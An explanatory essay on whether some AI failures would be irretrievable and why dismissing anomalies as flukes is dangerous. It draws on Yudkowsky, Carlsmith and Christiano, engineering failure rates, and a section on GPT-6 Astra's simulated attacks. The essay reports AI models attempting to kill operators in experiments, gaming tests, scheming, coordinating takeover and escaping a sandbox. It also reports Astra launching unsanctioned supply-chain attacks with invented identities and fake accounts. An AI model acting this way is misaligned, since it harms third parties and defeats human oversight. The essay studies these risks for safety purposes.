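# Catastrophic single failures in AI development and the dismissal of anomalies as flukes

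## The argument and the terms it uses

An irretrievable failure is one that removes the ability to correct it or to try again. Few technological failures are irretrievable. When a bridge collapses, for example, investigators study the wreck and the next designers do better. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, think that a sufficiently capable AI system could cause an irretrievable failure. The case that worries them most is human extinction. If such a failure is possible, it is dangerous for engineers to see a strange result, decide that it was probably a fluke, and carry on, even though this habit serves them well almost everywhere else.

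Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and his colleague Nate Soares make the point in a footnote in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the page *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* The footnote discusses laboratory experiments in which researchers could sometimes induce AI systems to try to kill their operators. Nobody can tell how much of this behaviour is role-play, imitating how AIs behave in stories, and how much comes from strategic reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares write that engineers will therefore be tempted to dismiss each case as unreal. They grant that the engineers may usually be correct, but argue that this is not enough "when one failure is lethal."

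Spelled out, the argument has four claims:

1. Some failures of AI systems would be irretrievable.
2. Where such a failure is possible, the failure rates that ordinary fields accept are too high.
3. Engineers and their organisations tend to discount single anomalies.
4. People must therefore judge alarms about such systems by a different standard from the usual one.

Someone can accept some of these claims without the others, for example by believing that an AI failure could be irretrievable while still thinking that today's developers handle odd results well. The conclusion doesn't strictly depend on the claim about engineers' habits. If one failure could be final, and ordinary failure rates are too high for that kind of failure, then alarms call for a different standard however careful the engineers are. The habit matters because it makes it unlikely that anyone will adopt the stricter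 standard unprompted. The conclusion also leaves the "different standard" unspecified. It could be anything from a written investigation of every unexplained result to a halt in the development of the most capable systems. Yudkowsky and Soares favour the halt, but a reader can accept all four claims and favour something much milder.

### How ordinary engineering learns from failure

A firm designing a toaster builds a few prototypes and runs them until something fails. If the lever sticks after several thousand presses, the engineers find the worn catch, change the part and run the test again. When the lever holds, the firm starts selling the toaster, and customers unknowingly continue the testing. If many of them return toasters with the same scorched wire, the engineers learn what to fix in the next model.

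The firm does not aim for zero defects, because preventing the last few would cost more than refunding them. Its engineers do not investigate every odd reading either. Suppose one toaster in a long test run shows a temperature spike, and a second run of the same toaster shows nothing. The engineer blames a loose probe and moves on. She is probably right. If she is wrong, the fault is still in the design, so it will show up again in another toaster and she can fix it then. Dismissing the spike therefore does little harm, and this depends less on her judgement than on a real fault recurring while somebody is still around to repair it.

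In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) illustrates the luxury of being able to try again with the toaster and with the programmer who can rewrite a line of code and rerun the program. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.) He remarks that human programmers would achieve far less if each could compile a program only once.

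Fields with deadlier products learn in the same way, but their failures kill people. In 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to a wire with worn insulation beside a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen and flammable material. They changed the spacecraft, and six of the seven later missions that attempted a Moon landing succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this case in *Will there be warning shots?*, another page of their supplement. They also cite the investigations that follow every airplane crash, which have helped keep fatal accidents in the United States below one per twenty million flight hours. NASA and the airlines survived their failures, understood their machines well enough to find the causes, and could apply the lessons to later flights.

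Learning from failure also depends on somebody noticing the failure. Reliability engineers, who manage the risk of equipment breaking down, distinguish evident failures, which prompt repairs, from hidden ones, which go unrepaired until someone discovers them. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), an essay by a former risk assessor at ExxonMobil, explains the difference with tyres. A driver notices a flat tyre at once but discovers a flat spare only when she needs it. Similarly, a rarely used valve in a refinery can be stuck open without anyone noticing until an operator has to shut off the fuel to a burning furnace.

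According to the same essay, mature industries tolerate less risk when an accident would do more harm. They accept a small yearly chance that an accident kills one worker. When an accident could poison a nearby city, they require long assessments and several redundant layers of protection, and they don't begin the operation at all unless someone can show that it is safe enough. The second claim extends this existing practice to a worse outcome from AI.

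### How companies build and release AI systems

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour is learned in training rather than written by a programmer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages of development. The developer starts with a neural network, a large web of simple processing units in layers, and an enormous collection of text, images or other data. In pre-training, the network produces outputs, and an algorithm measures how wrong they are and adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, to make the next outputs a little better. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a broadly informed but unrefined "base model". In post-training, the developer shapes this model for use, partly by showing it good examples and partly by reinforcement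 learning, which strengthens whatever led to rewarded outputs and weakens whatever led to penalised ones.

An engineer can open a faulty toaster and find the worn catch, but an AI developer who opens a model finds billions of numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that when a model does something nobody predicted, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without working out exactly what went wrong. This is a hostile summary of the industry's practice, though retraining is the tool most readily available to developers.

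Developers test models through evaluations, which are systematic assessments of what a model can do and tends to do. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that produce a score. Others are red-teaming, in which people search for inputs that cause bad behaviour. Bengio and colleagues warn that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

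Deployment means putting a system into operational use. The developer combines the model with other components, such as a chat window, a filter for harmful content or access to the web, and releases the result to customers. It can also deploy the system internally, so a model may be doing consequential work before anyone outside the company has seen it. After deployment, the developer monitors the system by collecting complaints and performance data, and updates it. Toaster makers follow the same cycle, and it works tolerably well for most faults in AI systems. For example, a developer can update a chatbot that gives bad recipes so that it gives better ones the next month.

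An agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running code, over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes in its definition that an agent makes plans, adapts them as it goes, and may hand tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight. If a chatbot suggests a command that would erase a database, a person still has to run it, whereas an agent can run it itself. Developers therefore often test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent away from real systems. For example, a sandbox might contain an imitation of a company's network, where the agent can break things without harming the real one. The barriers that isolate a sandbox are mostly software, and they can have faults too.

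Misaligned behaviour is behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a program so that it passes its automatic checks. An agent that uses its skill to rewrite the checks so that anything passes is behaving in a misaligned way, whereas one that tries to repair the program and fails is incompetent. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the companies that build the most capable models still have no clear method for training them to pursue the intended goals reliably, and find it increasingly hard to tell a misaligned agent from an aligned one by testing.

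A very capable agent with misaligned goals could cause what Bengio and colleagues call a loss of control scenario, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. This is the leading candidate for an irretrievable failure. In an essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky gave the name "first critical try" to the first time people rely on an AI system that could cause an irretrievable failure if it went wrong.

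### Words for odd results and alarms

Engineers, statisticians and AI researchers use overlapping words for events that might be warnings. The meanings below are narrower than everyday usage.

- An anomaly is an observation that the accepted account of a system did not predict. In July 2022 passengers on *Titan*, a carbon-fibre submersible that carried tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic*, heard a loud bang during the ascent, and the sensors on the hull recorded a permanent change in strain.
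- A fluke is an anomaly that people put down to chance or to a one-off cause, and so take to be uninformative about the system's future behaviour. The toaster engineer who blamed a loose probe for the temperature spike was calling it a fluke.
- A near miss is an event that could have ended in serious harm but did not. Apollo 13 suffered a failure in space that could easily have killed its crew, who came home alive.
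- A warning shot is a real but survivable AI failure that shows a worse one is possible. One candidate is the incident of July 2026 in which agents from OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into systems of the company Hugging Face.
- A false alarm is an alarm when nothing is wrong, such as a smoke detector that goes off because of burnt toast.
- A miss is the absence of an alarm, or of a response, when something is wrong. A smoke detector with a flat battery during a fire produces a miss, and so does a working one that the household ignores.

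An anomaly is something somebody observed, and calling it a fluke is a judgment that can be mistaken. The submersible *Titan* made several more deep dives without trouble after a bang, and each must have made the bang look less important. In June 2023 the hull imploded and killed everyone aboard.

False alarms trade off against misses. A more sensitive smoke detector misses fewer fires but goes off more often when someone makes toast. Taking out the battery would prevent all false alarms, but the detector would then miss every fire. Choosing a sensitivity therefore means choosing which error to risk more often.

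Writers on AI policy often set a stricter standard for a warning shot than the definition above. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, an analysis of which disasters might change policy, counts a warning shot as successful only if effective action follows. One condition for success is surprise. The event probably has to fall well outside what observers had thought plausible, or they will dismiss it as a fluke, even if the failure was serious.

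### Which claims are in dispute

The claim that some AI failures would be irretrievable attracts the most opposition. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as the models improve, which would mean that nobody has to get everything right at the first attempt. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom readers quoted in the comments on *Irretrievability*, accuses Yudkowsky of switching between two claims, that people must succeed on the first critical try and that they can learn nothing useful before it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics say their work will destroy the world, reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book because it comes closest to a standard statement of that case.

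Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic than the four claims require. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book for Lawfare, recalls an April 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky called survival "unattainable". The argument about flukes requires only a real possibility of an irretrievable failure, so rejecting his forecast does not refute it.

Much of the disagreement about acceptable failure rates concerns what has to fail before disaster follows. Developers increasingly combine safeguards in training, at release and in later monitoring, a strategy called defence-in-depth. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the strategy's purpose as limiting the effect of any single safeguard's failure. If the safeguards fail independently, together they can prevent a disaster even when each is fairly unreliable, but whether they do is an empirical question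 for each system.

Older industries have a long record of discounting anomalies, but it is harder to establish that AI companies do the same. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that these companies are prone to what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation comes to treat a departure from its own safety standard as normal because no disaster has followed. They concede that the available evidence also fits a kinder reading, in which the companies are learning and adapting under difficult conditions. They also concede that people in AI are more aware of such risks than NASA was before its disasters.

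People who accept the rest of the argument can still disagree about which alarms justify the expense and delay of stopping work. A developer that stopped for every strange output would never finish a test run.

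## Failures that leave no second attempt

Whether a failure is irretrievable depends on what people can still do afterwards. Suppose a water company accidentally poisons a city's supply. Nobody can bring back the people who die, but the failure is retrievable because engineers can shut the valves, find the cause and run the system more safely. It would be irretrievable if it left nobody able to stop the poisoning or supply water again.

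Failures also differ in who loses the chance to try again. If an entrepreneur spends all her investors' money on a shoe that falls apart, she loses her one chance with that company, but other firms go on making shoes. The argument about AI concerns a failure that would leave people dead or permanently powerless, so humanity as a whole would have no second attempt.

A failure can be large, costly or novel and still allow a second attempt. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would leave billions of survivors, who could develop a vaccine and prepare for the next pandemic. A space agency that loses a billion-dollar probe can build another, and a cook whose first soufflé collapses can bake a second.

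Novelty still matters, because people are more likely to fail at something they have never done. In a comment on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines the two parts of the phrase "first critical try". A try is critical if its failure would be unacceptable, and it is a first try to the extent that it differs in important ways from everything that came before. If a new crew flies to the space station in a capsule identical to ten that have already flown there, the flight is critical for the crew but hardly a first try. Kokotajlo expects building a safe superintelligence to be both critical and a first try.

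### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky set out the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), the essay on MIRI's website in which he discusses the first critical try. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.) It has four premises:

1. Once an AI is able to kill or disempower humanity, a bad enough failure leaves nobody to try again.
2. The evidence that people gather beforehand must therefore come from AIs that could not do this.
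3. The change from harmless conditions to dangerous ones may break methods that worked until then.
4. Failure is not improbable.

To show how much retries matter, Yudkowsky imagines that people could go back four years whenever an AI destroyed everything. He thinks that within a hundred years they would learn which ideas work, so he doesn't think a safe superintelligence is impossible. His standard for success is also low, since he would accept a powerful AI with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. His concern is that people have to find a method that works when they wouldn't survive trying one that fails.

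The evidence has to come from harmless systems because nobody can train an AI by letting it kill its operators and then penalising it. Yudkowsky compares this with deciding whom to trust with money. Someone who returns ten dollars may still steal a billion, because he can work out when stealing is worthwhile. Similarly, an AI that reasons well would know whether it could overpower humanity, and people can safely experiment on it only while it can't.

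Yudkowsky also expects dangerous conditions to reveal problems that weaker systems never had. One is deception, in which an AI behaves well so that its developers will trust it and leave its goals alone. If deception appears neither unusually early nor unusually late among the problems of superintelligence, about half of those problems will appear only after AIs have started to deceive. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky grants that this would help if they foresaw the right problems, reproduced them, and found solutions that still worked on the stronger system, but he doubts that they can do all three.

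The fourth premise rests partly on how poorly anyone understands what happens inside an AI model, and partly on the record of other projects that allowed only one attempt. Yudkowsky describes three of these projects at length.

### Viking 1, Mars Observer and the Maginot Line

NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Engineers had built the lander to accept new software by radio so that they could fix problems after launch. In November 1982 they sent an update to stop the battery from draining too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. Without a working antenna the lander could not receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

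Yudkowsky concludes that a means of repair does not make a system retrievable if the means of repair can itself break. Developers who plan to correct a misaligned AI by retraining it are in a similar position if the AI can interfere with the retraining. But nobody can tell from one lost lander how often such updates fail. The engineers also had only one channel to Viking 1, whereas the operators of an AI in a data centre could retrain it or cut its power, at least until it copied itself elsewhere.

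The second case is Mars Observer, which NASA launched in September 1992 at a cost of $813 million. NASA lost contact with the probe after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit. According to Yudkowsky, the best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which built up in the feed lines in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA's engineers knew the relevant physics, had experience from earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but they could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on Earth.

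Mars Observer shows that able and careful people can miss a fault that develops only in real use. It is weaker evidence about how likely such faults are, because Yudkowsky picked a mission that failed. A commenter who used to be an aerospace engineer gives rough failure rates for cubesats, small satellites that universities and companies build from off-the-shelf components. Up to about 2009, around half never made contact after launch or went silent within days. The rate later fell to around a fifth. The commenter attributes most of this improvement to companies that launched many copies of one design and to universities that bought parts with a record of earlier flights. That fits Yudkowsky's view that novelty makes failure more likely. But about half of the early cubesats worked, and their builders had less reason to be careful than someone whose mistake could kill everyone.

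Yudkowsky's third case comes from war. In 1929 France began to build the Maginot Line, an expensive chain of border forts meant to prevent a sudden German victory. The forts did not cover everything. French planners expected an army to take at least three days, and probably a week, to cross the forested Ardennes, which would give them time to move troops there. They disregarded war games suggesting that Germany might attack that way. In May 1940 the German army crossed the Ardennes faster than the planners had expected, and France fell.

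Yudkowsky imagines a French official who argues that France has more than one try at the war, because its soldiers will fight many battles and it can survive losing some. The official commits the fallacy of composition by assuming that France could recover from losing the war because it could recover from losing most of the battles. People make the same mistake about AI if they reason that developers can fix whatever comes next because they have fixed thousands of faulty chatbots.

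Another commenter, relying on military historians, disputes this account of the Maginot Line and says France built the forts to steer the German army into Belgium, where the French could meet it in one decisive battle. The forts worked as planned, but the French army lost the battle. If so, the mistake was in the wider strategy rather than the forts, but France still could not revise that strategy after it failed.

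A stronger objection is that Germany also had only one chance at its invasion, and it succeeded. When two equal opponents fight once, each has about a fifty per cent chance of winning, so the lack of a retry cannot by itself make failure likely. France's defeat was also not entirely irretrievable, because other countries kept fighting and helped to free it four years later. If humanity as a whole lost to its AIs, it would have no allies left to free it.

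### When a critical try is worth worrying about

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith shows that little follows from the mere existence of a critical try. He counts any act that relies on an assumption as a critical try relative to that assumption if being wrong would be disastrous. A person who sips from a new bottle of water, for example, assumes that it doesn't contain a deadly poison. If it does, she won't survive to learn from her mistake, but drinking is still sensible because poison is extremely unlikely. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends mostly on its fourth premise, that failure is not improbable.

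Carlsmith adds that people can be uncertain about a danger even when their skill makes no difference to it. Suppose a developer doesn't know whether its new model is scheming, which means pretending to be aligned in order to gain power later. Perhaps the usual training methods never produce schemers, in which case even an incompetent developer would survive. But if the developer releases the model without knowing this, it is still gambling.

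For AI, Carlsmith ties the first critical try to a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines roughly as the ability to kill or disempower all humans if the AIs try. Until AIs have this advantage, people are safe from takeover even if the AIs have terrible goals. Once AIs have it, people's survival depends on what the AIs choose to do. He distinguishes four kinds of advantage by how many AIs would have to go wrong, and how closely together.

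| Kind of advantage | What would be enough to disempower humanity | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries to take over, without help from other AIs | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to defeat any single agent |
| Coordination | Several agents agree to take over together | Rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and stop them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Several agents seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Very hard to prevent, because cutting off communication isn't enough |
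| Long-term correlation | Several agents seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Notice and correct each case before the next one begins |

Carlsmith thinks that people can plausibly prevent a unilateral advantage and should work towards this, but preventing it may create a coordination advantage. A company may need an AI that hacks better than any human to defend its network against another such AI, and it may need a second AI to supervise an assistant whose work no human understands. The more people rely on AIs to restrain each other, the worse off they would be if all the AIs cooperated. Carlsmith sees some ways to reduce this reliance, such as security tools that are not agents and technologies that favour the defender, but he still expects some group of AIs to gain a coordination advantage eventually if AI development continues unabated.

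AI failures can be correlated even if the AIs have never communicated. A war or natural disaster could weaken human institutions and give many AIs a reason to seize power at the same moment. One AI's open rebellion could also prompt others to join. If the rebellions were six months apart, people would have a better chance of recovering from one before they faced the next.

Yudkowsky is unimpressed by the idea that several superintelligences would keep each other in check, because if the scheme fails, everyone is dead and nobody gets to try again. He compares such plans to the wings of an aeroplane, which hold it up without making it weightless. Carlsmith's reasoning about the bottle of water supports the same conclusion, because a developer who relies on AIs to restrain each other is making a critical try relative to the assumption that they will. But the arrangement could still make disaster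 less likely, since a whole group has to go wrong together when the AIs have only a coordination advantage, whereas one AI's bad goals are enough when it has a unilateral advantage. How much safer this is depends on whether the AIs share the same faults.

The first critical try may go unnoticed. Carlsmith points out that the probability that a takeover attempt would succeed might rise gradually from one generation of AIs to the next. In that case, no single release would clearly be the one that mattered. A developer that assumes its model is too weak to be dangerous could also be making a critical try without recognising it. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests that people could lose meaningful control before any AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, by handing over more and more decisions.

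### How much people can learn from survivable failures

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts much of Yudkowsky's case. He thinks powerful AIs have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. But he expects people to learn a lot before the first critical try.

One of Christiano's reasons is that developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases, so they never have to prepare a weak AI and then release a vastly stronger one. He also thinks that researchers can study deception in advance. Solving it would let them study any problems it was hiding, while failing to solve it would be fatal whether or not those problems existed. He expects AIs to speed up alignment research, by proposing ideas and finding flaws in them, before any AI becomes catastrophically dangerous.

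But Christiano also sees a serious weakness in relying on experience, because developers can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so their failures will not force them to solve it in time. An AI developer can keep selling a model that works well enough without knowing what it would do with more power, whereas an engineer whose bridge keeps falling down has to find out why. Christiano concludes that needing to succeed on the first critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder for scientists.

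Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, complained in 2022 that Yudkowsky was downplaying trial and error with weaker systems. He expanded on this in a 2026 comment on *Irretrievability*, arguing that each level of AI capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that what people do with less capable AIs beforehand can change that probability substantially. They can study how the weaker AIs go wrong, use them for research and strengthen the world's defences. He says how much this helps depends on how long people have, how well they use the time, and how closely the weaker AIs resemble the stronger ones.

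On this picture, humanity faces several critical tries before it either fails or can safely hand the problem to trustworthy AIs. Kokotajlo also expects several, because each generation of AIs may help to build the next. He guesses that a single first critical try would fail about one time in three if the usual human optimism were the only obstacle. If there were two such tries, independent of each other, surviving the first would not reduce the risk at the second, and the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or about 56 per cent. His estimate of the danger from current plans is higher still, mainly because companies are racing each other and understand their systems poorly.

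Yudkowsky and his defenders reply that he never denied that people can learn beforehand. *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* describes a workshop exercise in which participants have to place a cup where they predict a metal ball will land after rolling down a toy-car ramp and off the edge. They may measure the ball and the ramp, roll the ball partway and stop it, or throw it through the air, but they may make only one complete run. Having a single try is therefore compatible with experimenting first, though the experiments may not teach participants enough.

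One of Yudkowsky's defenders makes the same point with the example of a painter who asks whether she will sell enough paintings to cover the rent. Telling her that selling paintings brings in money does not answer her question. Yudkowsky's original essay partly supports this reading, since it says plainly that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. But other passages are so pessimistic about the value of this information that one reader calls Christiano's accusation, that Yudkowsky rules out useful learning, only a mild exaggeration.

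Both sides therefore accept that earlier experiments teach something, but disagree about how much of it will carry over to a dangerous system. Several commenters complain that *Irretrievability* offers no way to estimate this. Its historical cases show that earlier experiments can teach too little, which Christiano and Marks do not deny.

Christiano's point about gradual training helps only if a problem leaves some trace in weaker systems. A commenter illustrates this with the worry that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Setting off a bomb a tenth as powerful, and then one twice as powerful as that, would not by itself show that the full-sized bomb was safe. Physicists would need to measure something in the small explosions that let them predict the large one. AI systems have already left some traces to measure, such as the attempts to kill operators in laboratory experiments, which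 supports Christiano and Marks. However, good behaviour in tests becomes weaker evidence as models get better at telling tests from real use.

*Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* makes a more optimistic case from past successes. Engineers can trust a bridge the first time they build it because their blueprints are good enough. Before physicists set off a nuclear explosion, they satisfied themselves that it would not ignite the atmosphere. Both groups succeeded on the first try because they could apply theories confirmed by decades of experiments to the new case. The essay concedes that nobody is close to having strict bounds of this kind for AGI, and that companies might build AGI before anyone has them. It therefore gives a reason to think that the first critical try can succeed, but much less reason to think that today's developers are ready for it.

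### Hard cases

One commenter uses the example of a large asteroid on course for Earth to ask whether calling a problem "one-shot" adds anything to saying that it could cause extinction. Another replies that what matters is the effect of a failed attempt. If a rocket misses the asteroid and there is time to launch another, the failure is retrievable, and only the deadline limits the number of tries. But if people can only build a shield close to Earth, they won't know whether it works until the asteroid arrives, when it is too late to build another. A mission that broke the asteroid into many deadly pieces could also be irretrievable. Practising on harmless asteroids first can make the attempt less novel, but Yudkowsky argues that nobody can practise on a harmless superintelligence.

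If the first moon landing had failed, the two astronauts who landed could have died, but NASA would still have been able to investigate and launch again. Carlsmith cites the landing as proof that people sometimes get complex technical things right the first time. He says they generally do so by working in safer conditions that are similar enough to the dangerous ones. Two months before the landing, for example, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about fifteen kilometres of the surface and came back.

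Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. Anyone can copy them, so the developer can no longer correct problems by withdrawing or updating the model. People can still recover from some of the failures that follow. If criminals use the model to write malware, for example, the victims can repair their computers and strengthen their defences. Publishing becomes a critical try if the model, or something people could build from it, might be able to disempower humanity.

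Someone could also cause an irreversible catastrophe by using an AI to design and release a pathogen. Most such releases would leave survivors who could respond, but one that killed everyone, or destroyed the societies capable of responding, would allow no recovery. The AI would not need a decisive strategic advantage for this, or even goals of its own. An AI that released the pathogen itself would not have to take over successfully either, since, as one commenter remarks, it could wipe out humanity and then fail to keep itself running.

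An agent's escape from a sandbox is retrievable if people can find the agent, shut it down and repair what it damaged. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was retrievable by this standard. Escapes get harder to correct as agents become better at copying themselves and hiding. One commenter imagines an AI that spreads like a computer virus to so many machines that nobody could remove it. It would be a permanent nuisance, but people could still learn from the mistake and build safer systems as long as they could contain its effects. The failure would become irretrievable if the AI gained enough power that people could no longer resist it.

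A failed escape might even help people by alerting them to the danger. Another commenter fears that a series of clumsy attempts would instead convince people that misaligned AIs cannot do much harm. Companies would treat each attempt as an ordinary security fault and fix it, while later AIs learned from the failed attempts.

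## How reliable a system must be when one failure is too many

Avoiding even one irretrievable failure requires both a system that rarely fails and a limit on how many chances it gets to fail. Engineers count these chances, called the exposure, in runs, hours or users. A system that works perfectly through a week of testing can still be almost certain to fail over years of heavy use.

### How small risks add up

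Suppose an agent has a probability p of causing a serious failure each time it runs. Its chance of getting through one run safely is 1 − p. If the runs are independent, its chance of getting through n runs safely is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one serious failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the agent fails in one run per 1,000, someone who uses it once will almost certainly see it work. Over 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. Over 5,000 runs it is more than 99 per cent.

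People can also start from the risk they are willing to take and work out how reliable the system has to be. In *What are the flaws in this AGI argument?*, an online discussion of whether engineers could build an aligned AGI without making a mistake, a commenter supposes that humanity wants a 50 per cent chance of surviving ten years alongside a superintelligence. Ten years is about 3,652 days, so the chance of surviving one day, raised to the power of 3,652, must equal 0.5. The daily chance of survival must therefore be about 0.99981, which means a daily failure probability of about 0.00019, or 1 in 5,300. A 99 per cent chance of surviving the ten years would require a daily failure probability below about 1 in 360,000.

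In these calculations, p covers only the failures that cause the disaster, and most mistakes don't cause it. Another commenter in the same discussion points out that neural networks often keep working when their builders have accidentally left things out.

The sums also depend on p staying constant. If the risk is 1 per cent in the first year and then halves every year, the total stays just under 2 per cent however many years pass. A long future therefore doesn't make disaster inevitable, provided the yearly risk keeps falling fast enough.

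### Why averages mislead

If a firm's agent ruins one order in 1,000 and each ruined order costs $500, the firm can cover the loss by adding 50 cents to the price of every order. This works only because the firm is still taking orders after the failure.

Suppose instead that a player stakes all her savings every round. Ninety-nine times in a hundred they grow by 10 per cent, and otherwise she loses everything and has to stop. Her savings grow by 8.9 per cent in an average round, but she will probably be ruined within 100 rounds. If 1,000 people each play 100 rounds, about 634 of them end up with nothing. The other 366 each end up with nearly 14,000 times what they started with, which raises the group's average to about 5,000 times. A single player can't collect that average, and neither can humanity, because it gets only one game.

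It still makes sense to multiply the probability of extinction by how bad extinction would be. But it is a mistake to treat extinction as one bad run in a long series, because there would be no later runs to make up for it.

### What rates other fields accept

Most consumer software has no set maximum failure rate. Where a company does set one, it might promise that its online calendar will work 99.9 per cent of the time, which permits almost nine hours of outage a year. Customers complain about the outages but keep using the service.

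The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is much stricter, and the rate it accepts depends on how much harm a fault would do. The table below gives the limits from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance for makers of large passenger aircraft. A failure condition here is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more faults, such as the loss of all hydraulic power.

| Failure | Highest rate accepted |
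|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 per flight hour |
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries | About 1 in 100,000 per flight hour |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million per flight hour |
| Catastrophic: two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |

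The catastrophic limit applies to each failure condition separately. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces it to an overall goal of less than one accident caused by the aircraft's systems per 10 million hours. A typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

Even this standard allows for some crashes. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for thirty years, they log 90 million hours. At one accident per 10 million hours, they would have about nine accidents. Regulators can tolerate this because after each crash they can ground the fleet until investigators find the cause.

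The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a reactor's core, which holds the fuel, will be damaged. If each of the world's 400 or so reactors just met this benchmark, core damage would occur about once every 25 years. Core damage doesn't necessarily harm the public, because a thick containment building surrounds the core. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half the core melted, but the building held in most of the radioactive material.

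By the FAA's own reasoning, a failure that killed everyone should be far less probable than the loss of an aircraft.

### GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks

Recent tests of AI agents have found much higher rates of misbehaviour than these. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether OpenAI's flagship model would attack targets that its instructions did not cover (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The testers asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity exercise. Other AI models simulated everything it interacted with, so it could do no real damage. The testers also turned off the classifiers, separate programs that normally block such attacks.

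In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software that other people install to get into their systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed one in 29.2 per cent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute correct security reviews. It often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

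When AISI gave Astra clearer instructions, saying that anything not listed was out of bounds, the attacks became much rarer but did not stop, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

The 29.2 per cent figure comes from situations that AISI built so that an attack was possible and tempting, and few ordinary tasks are like that. OpenAI's standard safeguards were also off. The figure is therefore not Astra's chance of attacking someone when a customer uses it, let alone of causing a catastrophe. Astra may also have detected that the exercise was simulated and behaved differently as a result, which AISI considers the test's main limitation. Even a real supply-chain attack, though serious, would usually be possible to recover from, because developers could remove the malicious code and warn everyone who had installed it.

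Estimating a real-world rate from the test requires several numbers that nobody has. If one real task in 10,000 offered a similar opportunity, Astra took it 29.2 per cent of the time, and the other safeguards stopped 99 attacks in 100, Astra would complete an attack in about one task in 3.4 million. If customers gave it 10 million tasks a day, that would be about three attacks a day. Different guesses could easily make the answer a thousand times higher or lower.

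The result also depends heavily on the design of the test, so it is not a fixed property of the model. In OpenAI's own comparison, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In AISI's test, Astra did worse than Sol.

AISI's result shows that Astra's own restraint isn't reliable enough to be the only protection. AISI thinks the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation, and other agents had already broken into real systems during tests that summer. If a much more capable agent had the same weakness, the system's reliability would depend almost entirely on its other safeguards.

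### Layers of protection

OpenAI's *path to astra* gives an example of defence-in-depth against cyber abuse. OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers that look for abuse, and searches past activity for anything that got through.

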